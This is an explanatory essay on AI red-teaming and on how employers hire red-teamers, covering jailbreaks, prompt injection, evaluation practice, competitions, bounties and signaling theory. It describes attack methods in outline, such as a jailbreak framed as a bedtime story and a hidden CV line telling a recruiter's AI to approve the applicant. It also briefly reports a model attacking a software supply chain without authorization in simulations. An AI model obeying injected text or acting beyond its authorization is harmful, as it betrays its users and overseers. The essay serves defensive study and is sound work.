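# AI Red-Teaming as Evidence in Hiring, and the Ethics of Defensive Testing

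## What AI red-teaming is and who does it

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system for defensive purposes, to learn how it fails before someone with worse intentions does. The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on a computer. Companies, government institutes and non-profit groups employ people to do it, and people who want those jobs publish their own attacks and tests to show their skill. A published attack may also help someone misuse the model, so its value as evidence of skill is hard to separate from the ethics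 of producing it.

### The basic terms

A newspaper might offer its crossword solvers a chatbot that gives hints but must never give away an answer. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to enforce that rule, such as training the model to decline or adding a classifier, a second program that reads each reply and blocks those containing an answer. *Red-teaming* the bot means trying to talk it into giving answers away. An *evaluation* is a repeatable test with defined tasks and a scoring rule, such as sending 200 fixed requests and counting how many answers the bot reveals. Anyone can rerun it on a new version of the bot and compare the results.

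A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A solver who gets the crossword bot to reveal 14 across by asking for it inside a bedtime story has found a small jailbreak. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For the crossword bot, it would be one wording that draws out any answer to any puzzle. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's testing work with leading AI companies, contrasts it with a chatbot's one-off toxic remark. A universal jailbreak is more like a recipe that keeps yielding harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a real harmful project would need. Something is *dual use* when it serves both defence and attack. A list of the wordings that beat the crossword bot is dual use because the newspaper can use it to repair its filter and a cheat can use it to finish the puzzle.

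### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term formally as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Besides playing the enemy, red teams in this tradition challenged the assumptions in their own side's plans, which an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to do.

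Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The IADC Lexicon's *Red Team* entry takes its definition from a US government security glossary, which describes a group "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary's attack. Authorisation distinguishes a red team from well-meaning people who break into systems without permission.

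Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) describes how governments then began to set requirements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required red-teaming from developers of the large general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act, which the Council of the European Union adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose their adversarial testing.

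Red-teaming narrowed as it moved from older fields to generative AI. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people, observed three public events, and found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows the same steps: organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones. Drawing out bad behaviour mostly means writing prompts, by hand or by machine. Practitioners who come from older kinds of red-teaming often object that this leaves out much of what they learned there, above all examining the organisation that built the system and the conditions in which people will use it.

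### How testing a language model differs from testing software

A typical software flaw is a specific mistake, such as a form that doesn't check what a user types, and the same input usually triggers it every time. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same attack prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents, therefore treats jailbreak testing as a statistical question of how often, and under which variations of the attack, a tester can get the model to produce what it should refuse.

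An attacker can raise the chance of success by repeating a prompt. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A prompt that works one time in a hundred therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. This makes a single refusal weak evidence of safety, and it also makes a success hard to interpret unless the tester reports how many attempts came before it.

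Deciding whether an attack succeeded often takes judgment. When a tester gets a chatbot to write something, somebody must decide whether the text is harmful and whether it is accurate enough to help anyone do harm. Breaking into a database is easier to assess, because the tester either has the records or does not. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 covered risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with content that is unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data. In large automated tests, a second model usually judges the output, and its mistakes become mistakes in the result.

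The other difference is in how far the flaws can be fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares two flaws that look alike. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never treats data as a command. Prompt injection targets a language model instead. For example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. No comparable fix exists, because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make the attack rarer and limit the damage, but David C thinks they may never remove the flaw.

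Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, are more hopeful about jailbreaks. They write that a company that learns of one can usually fix it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two views are compatible, because fixing a reported jailbreak does not fix the ones nobody has found yet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. It also found that, for some categories of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. So far, progress on safeguards has meant that attacks take more effort, not that they are impossible. Computer hardware has a similar problem. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*,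 point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as unpatchable in general and manage with layers of partial defences.

### What testers work on, and who they are

People use "red-teaming" for at least three kinds of work, and a result from one of them says little about the others.

Attacking safeguards means testing whether the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help will hold against a determined attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes both automated attacks and long attacks by its in-house jailbreaking experts, on targets that include refusal training and classifiers. Developers use the same methods on their own models. Non-profits use them too, including FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. FAR.AI's ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), estimates what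 an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold, and for two of the models FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000. Independent researchers also attack safeguards, since an ordinary chatbot account is enough to begin, which probably also makes this the easiest kind of red-teaming for a job-seeker to attempt.

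Evaluators who measure dangerous capabilities want to know what a model could do for an attacker if no safeguards stood in the way. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so they try to get the best performance they can. Feffer and colleagues note that developers sometimes give experts a version of the model without its guardrails. By May 2025 the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations of hacking skills. It found that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so it also has teams of security and AI specialists work with the model directly, a method it calls expert probing. Outsiders seldom have that kind of access or staff, so developers and governments do much of this work, sometimes with help from commercial firms. The AI Security Institute and a firm called Irregular showed that tests underrate a model's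 hacking ability when they cap its computing budget too tightly. In July 2026 the institute assessed the Kimi K3 model jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI.

Some evaluations measure what a model will do rather than what it can do. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked a software supply chain without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

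Weak safeguards make a highly capable model dangerous, but if a model can't give criminals useful help, being easy to jailbreak only embarrasses its maker.

Testing a whole product also covers the software around the model, the data it reads, the tools it can call and the permissions it holds. The hidden line in the CV is a product-level flaw as much as a model-level one, since the harm depends on what the recruiter's system lets the model decide. Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Yet in the research they draw on, 69 papers on conventional red-teaming contain no case of a team exploiting an AI component, and 99 papers on AI red-teaming report no scanning for, or exploitation of, ordinary software flaws. Unpublished company work may well combine the two better. Agents have made the gap more pressing. The AI Security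 Institute stated in December 2025 that a red-teaming exercise on agents with the firm Gray Swan had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities.

These exercises vary widely in scale. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists some with fewer than 100 participants and some with more than 1,000, drawn from expert red-teamers, specialists in other fields and crowdworkers. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, testing of two models lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Short of time, some of those participants kept returning to the easiest kinds of harmful output to get, and harder risks may have gone untested.

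### The charge of security theatre

"We red-teamed the model" can therefore mean half a year of expert work or an afternoon with volunteers. Feffer and colleagues based the best-known criticism of the field on this variation. They examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counts as success. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and none came with a full account of costs. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no exercise led to a decision not to release the model. They conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without making anyone much safer.

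Later papers add to the complaint. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated attack tools have blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking, and cites Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can prepare the way for quantitative evaluations. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from existing practice that testers aim to identify everything that could go wrong with a system. But according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), they tend to cover what is easy to measure, what regulations address and what has already caused a public scandal.

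No model was held back, but a developer who fixes a flaw has no need to withhold the model. However, developers had no standard for reporting their fixes, so outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes were good enough. Feffer and colleagues also found that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism concerns what a company may claim after an exercise and gives no reason to stop red-teaming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls red-teaming empirically effective at finding vulnerabilities, while warning that red teams sometimes miss them.

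Several groups have proposed written standards, which should help if vagueness is the problem. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise: which version of the model is being tested, which threat, who is on the team, how much time and computing power they have, who will see the report, and who must fix what they find. Sinha and colleagues propose adopting rules of engagement from conventional security, which set the limits of a test in writing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests specifying the team's expertise, size, access and time for exercises that imitate the most capable attackers, and a protocol for retesting after repairs.

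This reply is partly convincing. FAR.AI's ranking is a better-specified claim because it names the models, compares them under identical conditions and gives a price, so a reader can argue with it. But the price still depends on which attacks FAR.AI thought to try, and no reporting standard can turn a failure to find flaws into proof that none exist. A company could also answer every question in a question bank and still choose an easy scope. No one has yet shown that red-teamers find more flaws when they follow such a standard, and Feffer and colleagues leave the evaluation of their question bank to future research.

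### Who can use a finding

The developer can use a finding to repair the model, and needs the exact prompts and the number of attempts. An employer can use it to judge the person who found it, alongside whatever else the job requires, and learns more from the tester's reasoning, the limits the tester set and an honest account of what failed. An attacker needs only the prompt that works, and can use it until the flaw is fixed. This is the argument for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately first and publishes later.

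## What employers ask for and how they select

Employers who advertised for AI red-teamers in 2026 wanted different proof of skill, so a strong candidate for one job could easily be a weak one for another. The AI Security Institute put research experience and peer-reviewed papers first. Anthropic wanted security work that anyone can look up. Trajectory Labs, a start-up, wanted people who had already jailbroken a leading model, and otherwise asked for little more than basic programming and the ability to work alone.

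### What the adverts ask for

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, described a team that attacks the safeguards of leading models and passes its findings to developers and governments. A good applicant would have hands-on research experience with language models, peer-reviewed publications at leading machine-learning venues, and clean, documented research code. Red-teaming experience, with any kind of system, was in a second list, of things strong candidates may also have.

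This order makes sense given the projects on offer, which include automating attacks on safeguards and building a benchmark for detecting misuse spread over many separate conversations with a model. A collection of clever prompts is weak evidence that someone can do this kind of research. Papers matter most for research scientists, who choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems that run the experiments, so code is probably better evidence for them.

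The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its model transparency team, with applications closing on 7 June 2026. It said it did not expect every research scientist to have designed and run alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it called such experience "useful signal".

Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), posted on 10 July and updated on 21 August, describes a job that has more to do with products. The work covers payment fraud, coordinated manipulation of accounts and the abuse of product features, as well as attacks on the model. The minimum qualifications include experience of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or similar work, experience of jailbreaking models, and a public body of work. The listing's examples of public work are blog posts,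 disclosed bug bounty reports and CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws).

OpenAI had at least four relevant jobs open in the summer of 2026. The *Red Team Specialist* job, for cyber risks, requires depth in either security or model evaluation, and enough knowledge of the other field to work across both. The person hired must distinguish a failed benchmark from a real danger by asking how reliable the behaviour is and whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The *Researcher, Misalignment Research* job involves building demonstrations of AI systems going badly wrong and turning them into repeatable evaluations. The *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* job is a senior penetration-testing role, and the *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job requires at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks.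 None of the four jobs requires public work. For the misalignment job, OpenAI says that high-impact internal work counts alongside publications and open-source projects, which helps people whose best work is confidential.

Smaller firms ask for less work experience and more direct evidence of skill. For its *AI Red Teamer* role, as listed in April 2026, Trajectory Labs requires applicants to have jailbroken models such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and highly values participation in jailbreaking competitions. For its *Red Team Engineer* role, listed in September 2026, Gray Swan requires only a year or more of experience in AI red-teaming or related research. Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where the public competes to break AI models, and considers experience competing there a plus. It also wants people who can write accessible reports, since its red-teamers work for outside clients.

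Hourly contract work is another way into red-teaming, though entry requirements vary. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, from July 2026, requires a degree and at least five years of professional experience, with investigative journalism and life sciences among the accepted fields. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)*, posted on 10 September 2026, sets no minimum number of years but asks for hands-on use of several models, a feel for adversarial prompts and clear writing. Handshake welcomes people from improv, puzzle design and other creative fields, and warns that the work involves regularly and deliberately producing violent, sexual and otherwise disturbing material.

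Only Anthropic, Trajectory Labs and Mercor present their main list as requirements. The other employers describe what a suitable person might have.

| Employer, role and date | Main duties | Required, or first on the list | Preferred | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team, closed 30 September 2026 | Attack safeguards; research new attacks; automate them | Language-model research; peer-reviewed papers; documented research code | Red-teaming or AI security; alignment or control research; production code | £65,000–145,000 |
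| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer, updated August 2026 | Attack products as a real adversary would; automate testing | Security testing; jailbreaking; novel attacks; public body of work | Machine-learning security; anti-fraud work | $320,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber red team, August 2026 | Measure hacking ability; test safeguards; some bug bounty work | Depth in security or in evaluations; ability to build testing tools | No separate list | $198,000–320,000 plus equity |
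| OpenAI, misalignment, June 2026 | Build worst-case demonstrations and evaluations | 4+ years in red-teaming or a related field; research record | Advanced degree | $295,000–445,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI, offensive security, June 2026 | Penetration-test agent products; help fix flaws | 7+ years of offensive security; experience with AI flaws | AI or data science background; start-up experience | $277,600–490,000 plus equity |
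| OpenAI, biosafety, June 2026 | Lead biological red-teaming; run the bio bounty | 8+ years of technical CBRN work | Running a bounty; AI safety evaluations | $158,400–320,000 plus equity |
| Trajectory Labs, April 2026 | Red-team leading developers' products | Successful jailbreaks; Python; command line and git | Competitions; security consulting; work with AI labs | "Competitive" |
| Gray Swan, September 2026 | Design Arena challenges; test clients' systems; report | 1+ year in AI red-teaming or related research; clear reports | Arena competing; attacks beyond prompt injection | $110,000–185,000 plus bonus and equity |
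| Mercor, July 2026 | Write adversarial prompts; document failures | Degree; 5+ years' experience; adversarial prompting or model evaluation | Jailbreak testing; expertise in a sensitive field | $70–84 an hour |
| Handshake, September 2026 | Write adversarial prompts; score replies | Hands-on use of several models; clear writing; ethical judgment | Scripting; content moderation; subject expertise | Not stated |

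Many of these ranges span several levels of seniority. At the Institute, the most junior of the five levels pays £65,000 to £75,000 and the most senior pays £145,000, and the Institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. A contractor working 40 hours a week for a full year at Mercor's July rate would earn about $146,000 to $175,000, but can't count on that because Mercor may shorten a project or end it early.

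Mercor's rates also vary. A 20 March copy of its listing *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) offered $50 to $111 an hour, so the title gave only the top of the range. In August, Mercor's job-bank entry *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026) offered $48 to $62 for adversarial work in English and Swedish. By that month, Mercor had closed another listing, *AI Red-Teamer*, and was directing applicants to a standing "talent network", which it says is not a specific job opening.

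### How Anthropic's advert changed during 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising an earlier version of the same job, *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, with almost identical duties. That version listed the public body of work in the same words, but under the heading "You may be a good fit if you have", and by the summer it had become a minimum qualification.

This change may only reflect a stricter heading, since Anthropic moved nearly the whole list with it, including penetration testing, web security skills, a record of novel attacks and good communication. The more informative change is a new requirement for experience of jailbreaking models and of testing large agent systems for prompt injection that isn't obvious. In January the closest item was experience with AI security, which strong candidates "may also have", and a good web penetration tester who had never attacked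 a language model could have met the whole first list. Anthropic also added testing frameworks made for language models to the item on custom automation.

Anthropic moved adaptability to unfamiliar threats from the first list to the preferred one and dropped the "proven ability to think like an attacker". Perhaps it decided that a record of attacks is better evidence of that ability than a claim to have the right mindset. It also removed "Staff", a seniority grade, from the title, but raised the bottom of the salary range from $300,000 to $320,000.

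Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every minimum qualification, and says that not all strong candidates will meet them all.

### The Institute's six selection stages

The AI Security Institute lists six stages for its Misuse Red Team and tells candidates to expect some or all of them, but it doesn't publish the questions. It did publish its interview criteria in an earlier advert, from 2025, which a job board reposted. They included choosing research problems, research engineering, writing code efficiently, knowledge of model evaluations, communication, and learning through coaching. If the criteria are still similar, candidates can infer roughly what each stage can test.

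The first stage is an initial assessment of the application. Technical applicants to the AI Security Institute send a CV and a short written statement, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. From these, a reader can check whether the applicant's papers and code exist and whether the applicant writes clearly, but can't tell who did the work on a paper with eight authors. The Institute said in the *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team, as of July 2026, that it might use AI tools to summarise applications and help rank them against the published criteria. Candidates may also use AI, provided that every example is true and comes from their own experience.

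A screening call comes next. The employer can use it to ask about motivation and practical matters such as location, and to find out whether the candidate can explain their work aloud without preparation.

The research interview is the best chance to find out whether the applicant did the work. An interviewer can ask why they chose a question, what they tried first and what would have changed their mind. Someone who ran the experiments can usually answer, while someone who contributed little, or who found a jailbreak by luck, will struggle. The interview is also a good place to assess two skills on the 2025 list, choosing research problems and knowing how model evaluations work.

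The careers page mentions technical interviews and take-home coding tests, which measure whether a candidate can write working code in limited time, a skill that conversation alone can't show. There is no public information on whether the red team's version includes attacking a model.

A behavioural interview follows, and it may matter more for red-teamers than for most programmers because many people learn to jailbreak alone. The Institute wants staff who prioritise team efforts over extensive solo work, and the 2025 criteria include interpersonal skills. An interviewer can ask about a past disagreement or a project that went wrong, although candidates can rehearse their answers.

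Candidates finish by meeting members of the senior leadership team, who can judge whether they would be credible explaining a finding to a minister's adviser or to a company whose model has just failed. Candidates also talk to non-technical staff, which is a fair test of the same skill.

A successful candidate must then pass a criminal record check and baseline security vetting. The Institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a higher clearance, the counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, so this clearance may be a bigger obstacle for foreign applicants than the visa. Applicants also have good reason not to build a portfolio from unauthorised break-ins, since these could lead to a criminal record.

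Some of the Institute's staff were hired without this kind of open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot that gave the Institute an allowance of exceptions to the usual recruitment rules. Jade Leung, the Institute's Chief Technology Adviser, says the resulting process let the Institute compete for sought-after specialists. The safeguards include publishing the exceptions the Commission approves at senior grades.

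### Work tests and trials elsewhere

Two non-government evaluation organisations are more open about how they test applicants. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. As of October 2026, its *Careers at Apollo* gives the length of almost every step: a 30-minute screening call, a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, typically three one-hour interviews on real work, and an hour with the leadership. For technical research, Apollo explicitly values evaluations and red-teaming done outside academia.

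Apollo also tells applicants how to prepare. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an advert open until 31 October 2025 with pay of £100,000 to £200,000, welcomed self-taught candidates and promised no generic coding puzzles. It suggested building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, an open-source framework for running such tests. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer*, an advert for a more engineering-focused job that closed on 3 January 2026, recommended the easier exercise of running evaluations that already exist in Inspect and using the results to compare models. The AI Security Institute also names Inspect in its red-team advert, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, runs it in the cloud. Staff at all three could therefore read and run a small, well-made Inspect evaluation without much trouble.

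METR relies on work tests even more heavily. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing, in a copy from March 2026, states that it judges candidates "primarily through work tests" and usually holds an in-person trial too. Its *Careers* page in autumn 2026 lists a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days. METR pays for tests and trials where visa rules allow. Its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* listing, from December 2025, offered $250,000 to $450,000.

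The trial used to be much longer. In 2024, METR's *Research assistant* advert described a final trial period of a few weeks. METR's general-interest form, first posted in 2023 and still online in June 2026, mentions one to four weeks (METR, 2026). An employer can see far more in a month than in two days, including how someone copes when an experiment fails. But few people with a job can take a month off to try for another, so a shorter trial lets more of them compete.

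Trajectory Labs tests applicants on a small version of the job. They fill in a short form, play a game in which they jailbreak a leading model, talk to the founders for 30 minutes, and may then get an offer. None of these steps tests research judgment, though hiring for this job may not require that. Gray Swan sets a task related to the role and then contacts three to five referees. Contract work involves less scrutiny. In February 2026, according to a reposted advert for Mercor's *AI Red Teamer* role, applicants uploaded a résumé, answered an AI interviewer's questions about it and submitted a form, all in 20 to 30 minutes.

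AI models have made take-home tests less reliable. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes one that Anthropic has given since early 2024 to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making models run faster. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it, and dozens now work at the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit, and Anthropic has had to revise the test three times. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home test that the same model solved almost at once.

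These examples come from ordinary engineering, not red-teaming, but an exercise in building an evaluation is also mostly coding. Employers who want to see a candidate's own thinking will probably give more weight to live interviews and in-person trials, where candidates have to explain each choice as they make it.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan's Arena is the best-documented competition with a link to jobs. Entry is open to people without a degree or an employer. Contestants try to make AI models, whose names are hidden, do things their instructions forbid. In the agent challenge Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, the targets included shopping assistants and financial advisers. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports nearly 2,000 contestants, 22 models, 44 forbidden behaviours and 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 900 per person. HackAPrompt is another public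 contest in attacking language models.

Scoring rewards volume and speed. Gray Swan's announcement of the 2025 challenge, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, promised prizes for both, with the AI Security Institute and automated judges deciding what counted as a success. One contestant tied for the most breaks, with 924, but placed fourth because others had reached that total sooner. In another challenge, Gray Swan required an attack to succeed in every one of several test cases, so one lucky run was not enough. Contestants made 64,844 submissions, of which 4,389 (about 7%) passed. A score under those rules is better evidence of a method that works, but it does not establish how well such scores predict ability on the job.

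Most competitors earn modest amounts. The 2025 agent challenge paid out $171,800, an average of about $90 per participant. Forbes profiled a competitor, Bettridge, who had entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a redesigned Arena and a $300,000 challenge to find new red-teamers, with its largest prize pool so far.

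Gray Swan has promoted the Arena as a route to employment from early on. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* offered winners priority consideration for jobs and internships at the company. By June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) reported that it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among the participants, and had taken on interns. It was then launching weekly practice challenges that add each person's successful attacks to a public profile. Croft reports that more than fourteen winners had been hired or contracted since the Arena opened.

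Fourteen people is under 1% of the nearly 2,000 in the agent challenge alone, but that percentage is a poor estimate of anyone's chances of being hired. It may be too low, because many contestants already had jobs and weren't looking for one, and the count leaves out anyone hired by another company. It may also be too high, because the count includes contractors as well as employees. Some 15,000 people had used the Arena by the time of the Forbes article, so the true share at Gray Swan may be lower still. The figures do support the view that contestants can get hired this way and that those near the top of the leaderboard are favoured.

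### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays for individual flaws, and some programmes choose which researchers can take part. The OpenAI biosafety advert describes a bio bounty in which staff review applications, invite known experts and set challenge questions. Before OpenAI makes an award, a specialist judges the submission's severity, impact and novelty, and how the flaw might be mitigated. Such an award is stronger evidence than a screenshot on social media because an expert inside the company found the flaw real and worth paying for.

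Employers use bounties as evidence in different ways. Anthropic requires red-team engineers to have a public body of work and accepts disclosed bounty reports as part of it, but researchers can use these only if the programme allows disclosure. METR used its own bounty to recruit. On a 2025 copy of its *Roles* page, it suggested that people try the bounty to see whether the work appealed to them, and said it might consider those who did especially well for a full-time job. Neither organisation says how many bounty hunters it later hired.

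Bounty work can also lead to a job handling other people's reports. OpenAI's cyber red-teamers spend part of their time on its Safety Bug Bounty, particularly on reports that need security expertise. For the biosafety post, experience running a bounty is an advantage. Someone who has filed good reports and seen why a company rejected weaker ones has a head start in this work.

### Fellowships

Fellowships give people time, money and a mentor, and they provide the only placement rate that a candidate can use. The Anthropic AI Security Fellow programme took applications until 12 January 2026 for groups starting in May and July. It required no previous experience, but applicants had to be fluent in Python, free to work full-time for four months, and already entitled to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because the programme did not sponsor visas. Selection began with an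 application and reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Bug bounty awards, CVEs and penetration testing all counted in an applicant's favour.

Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week in the United States, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. They work with a mentor on a research project, mostly using public models and tools, and aim to produce something they can publish. They do not receive a score at the end. Anthropic says that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, that over 40% received a full-time offer from the company, and that it supported many others who went on to safety work elsewhere.

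Forty per cent is high, but the fellows had already passed a demanding selection, and Anthropic does not say how many people applied. Some fellows would probably have found safety jobs without the programme. The figure covers earlier groups, so it may not hold for those in 2026, and it counts offers, not people who started work. Fellows spend four months doing research in front of potential colleagues, longer than any work trial METR has described. This probably explains part of the conversion rate, as does the paper that most fellows have produced by the end. MATS, another mentored research programme in AI safety, has the same basic form.

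### Who actually gets hired

Job adverts show what employers ask for, but they are weak evidence of whom employers hire. The Institute presents its criteria as examples and does not expect one person to meet them all. Gray Swan tells people who lack some of the listed experience to consider applying anyway, and says it cares more about what they can do than about credentials. An employer may advertise for seven years' experience and hire someone with four, or list public work as a minimum requirement and waive it for a candidate whom a trusted colleague recommends. Without data on applicants and hires, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

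One public account links a hire to red-team results. Croft's article for Gray Swan profiles Kameron, the contestant who came fourth with 924 breaks, competing as "Clovis Mint". Gray Swan made him a red-team engineer, and he describes moving from finding attacks to designing challenges that are harder to game. The article presents his leaderboard result as his "resume", but he already worked in application security at the games company Blizzard and kept that job while working for Gray Swan. His Arena record may have got him noticed, but he also had the security background that Gray Swan lists in its advert. The article is also promotional, since it ends by inviting readers to compete.

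Candidates' accounts suggest that different evidence matters at different stages of hiring. Sapora (2026), a machine-learning researcher writing about her job search, estimates that getting regular callbacks from top AI labs takes three or more first-author papers and at least one internship or industry job. She thinks more papers won't help once interviews begin, and that interviewers often haven't looked at the CV. This is one person's experience of research hiring in general, and red-team jobs may differ. If she is right, a candidate who already has interviews lined up would do better to practise explaining their most recent attack than to look for a new one.

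## What an attack or an evaluation shows about the candidate

A jailbreak in a portfolio proves that somebody got past a safeguard at least once. The same result could come from a skilled tester, a lucky one, or someone who ran another person's program. An employer wants to know whether the candidate will find flaws in the next model too, and can rarely check this before hiring.

### When a signal separates able candidates from the rest

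Economists describe this problem with a model from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The employer in the model can't see how productive applicants are, so it judges them by signals, which are things they can change about themselves, such as their education. Acquiring a signal can take money, time and mental strain. A signal distinguishes able applicants only if acquiring it takes less from them, overall, than from others.

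Suppose a published jailbreak improves a candidate's job prospects by an amount worth 5. On the same scale, the effort of producing it is 2 for an able candidate and 8 for a less able one. Able candidates publish because they gain 3 overall, while less able candidates don't because they would lose 3. An employer who knows this can treat anyone with a published jailbreak as able.

Suppose someone then releases a tool that automates much of the work, and the effort falls to 1 for able candidates and 3 for less able ones. The benefit of publishing is 5, so able candidates gain 4 and less able ones gain 2. Both groups publish, and the employer can't tell them apart. The jailbreak still takes less able candidates three times as much effort, but publishing it distinguishes the groups only if the benefit falls between the two levels of effort.

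The employer can respond by asking for two jailbreaks, which would cost able candidates 2 and less able ones 6, so that only the able would find it worthwhile. In Spence's own, similar example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and education costs the less productive workers twice as much. An employer who pays the higher wage only above a certain level of education will separate the groups, provided that level is neither so low that everyone reaches it nor so high that nobody does. Within that range, raising the required level only makes the productive workers spend more to prove the same thing.

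Spence's example assumes two types of candidate and an education that makes nobody more productive. Real candidates vary more than that, and people who practise jailbreaking presumably get better at it. Spence noted that a signal may work for one kind of job and fail for another, because how hard it is to acquire can depend on one ability and be unrelated to another. That would fit red-teaming, where employers ask for very different proof of skill.

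Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found direct evidence of a signal losing its value in another job market. They studied Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers turned to work histories, which a writing tool can't improve.

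### How far automation has cheapened jailbreaks

Nobody seems to have measured how much time and effort a jailbreak takes candidates of different ability, so we have to infer how far this has happened to red-teaming from how well automated and reused attacks work. The answer depends heavily on the target.

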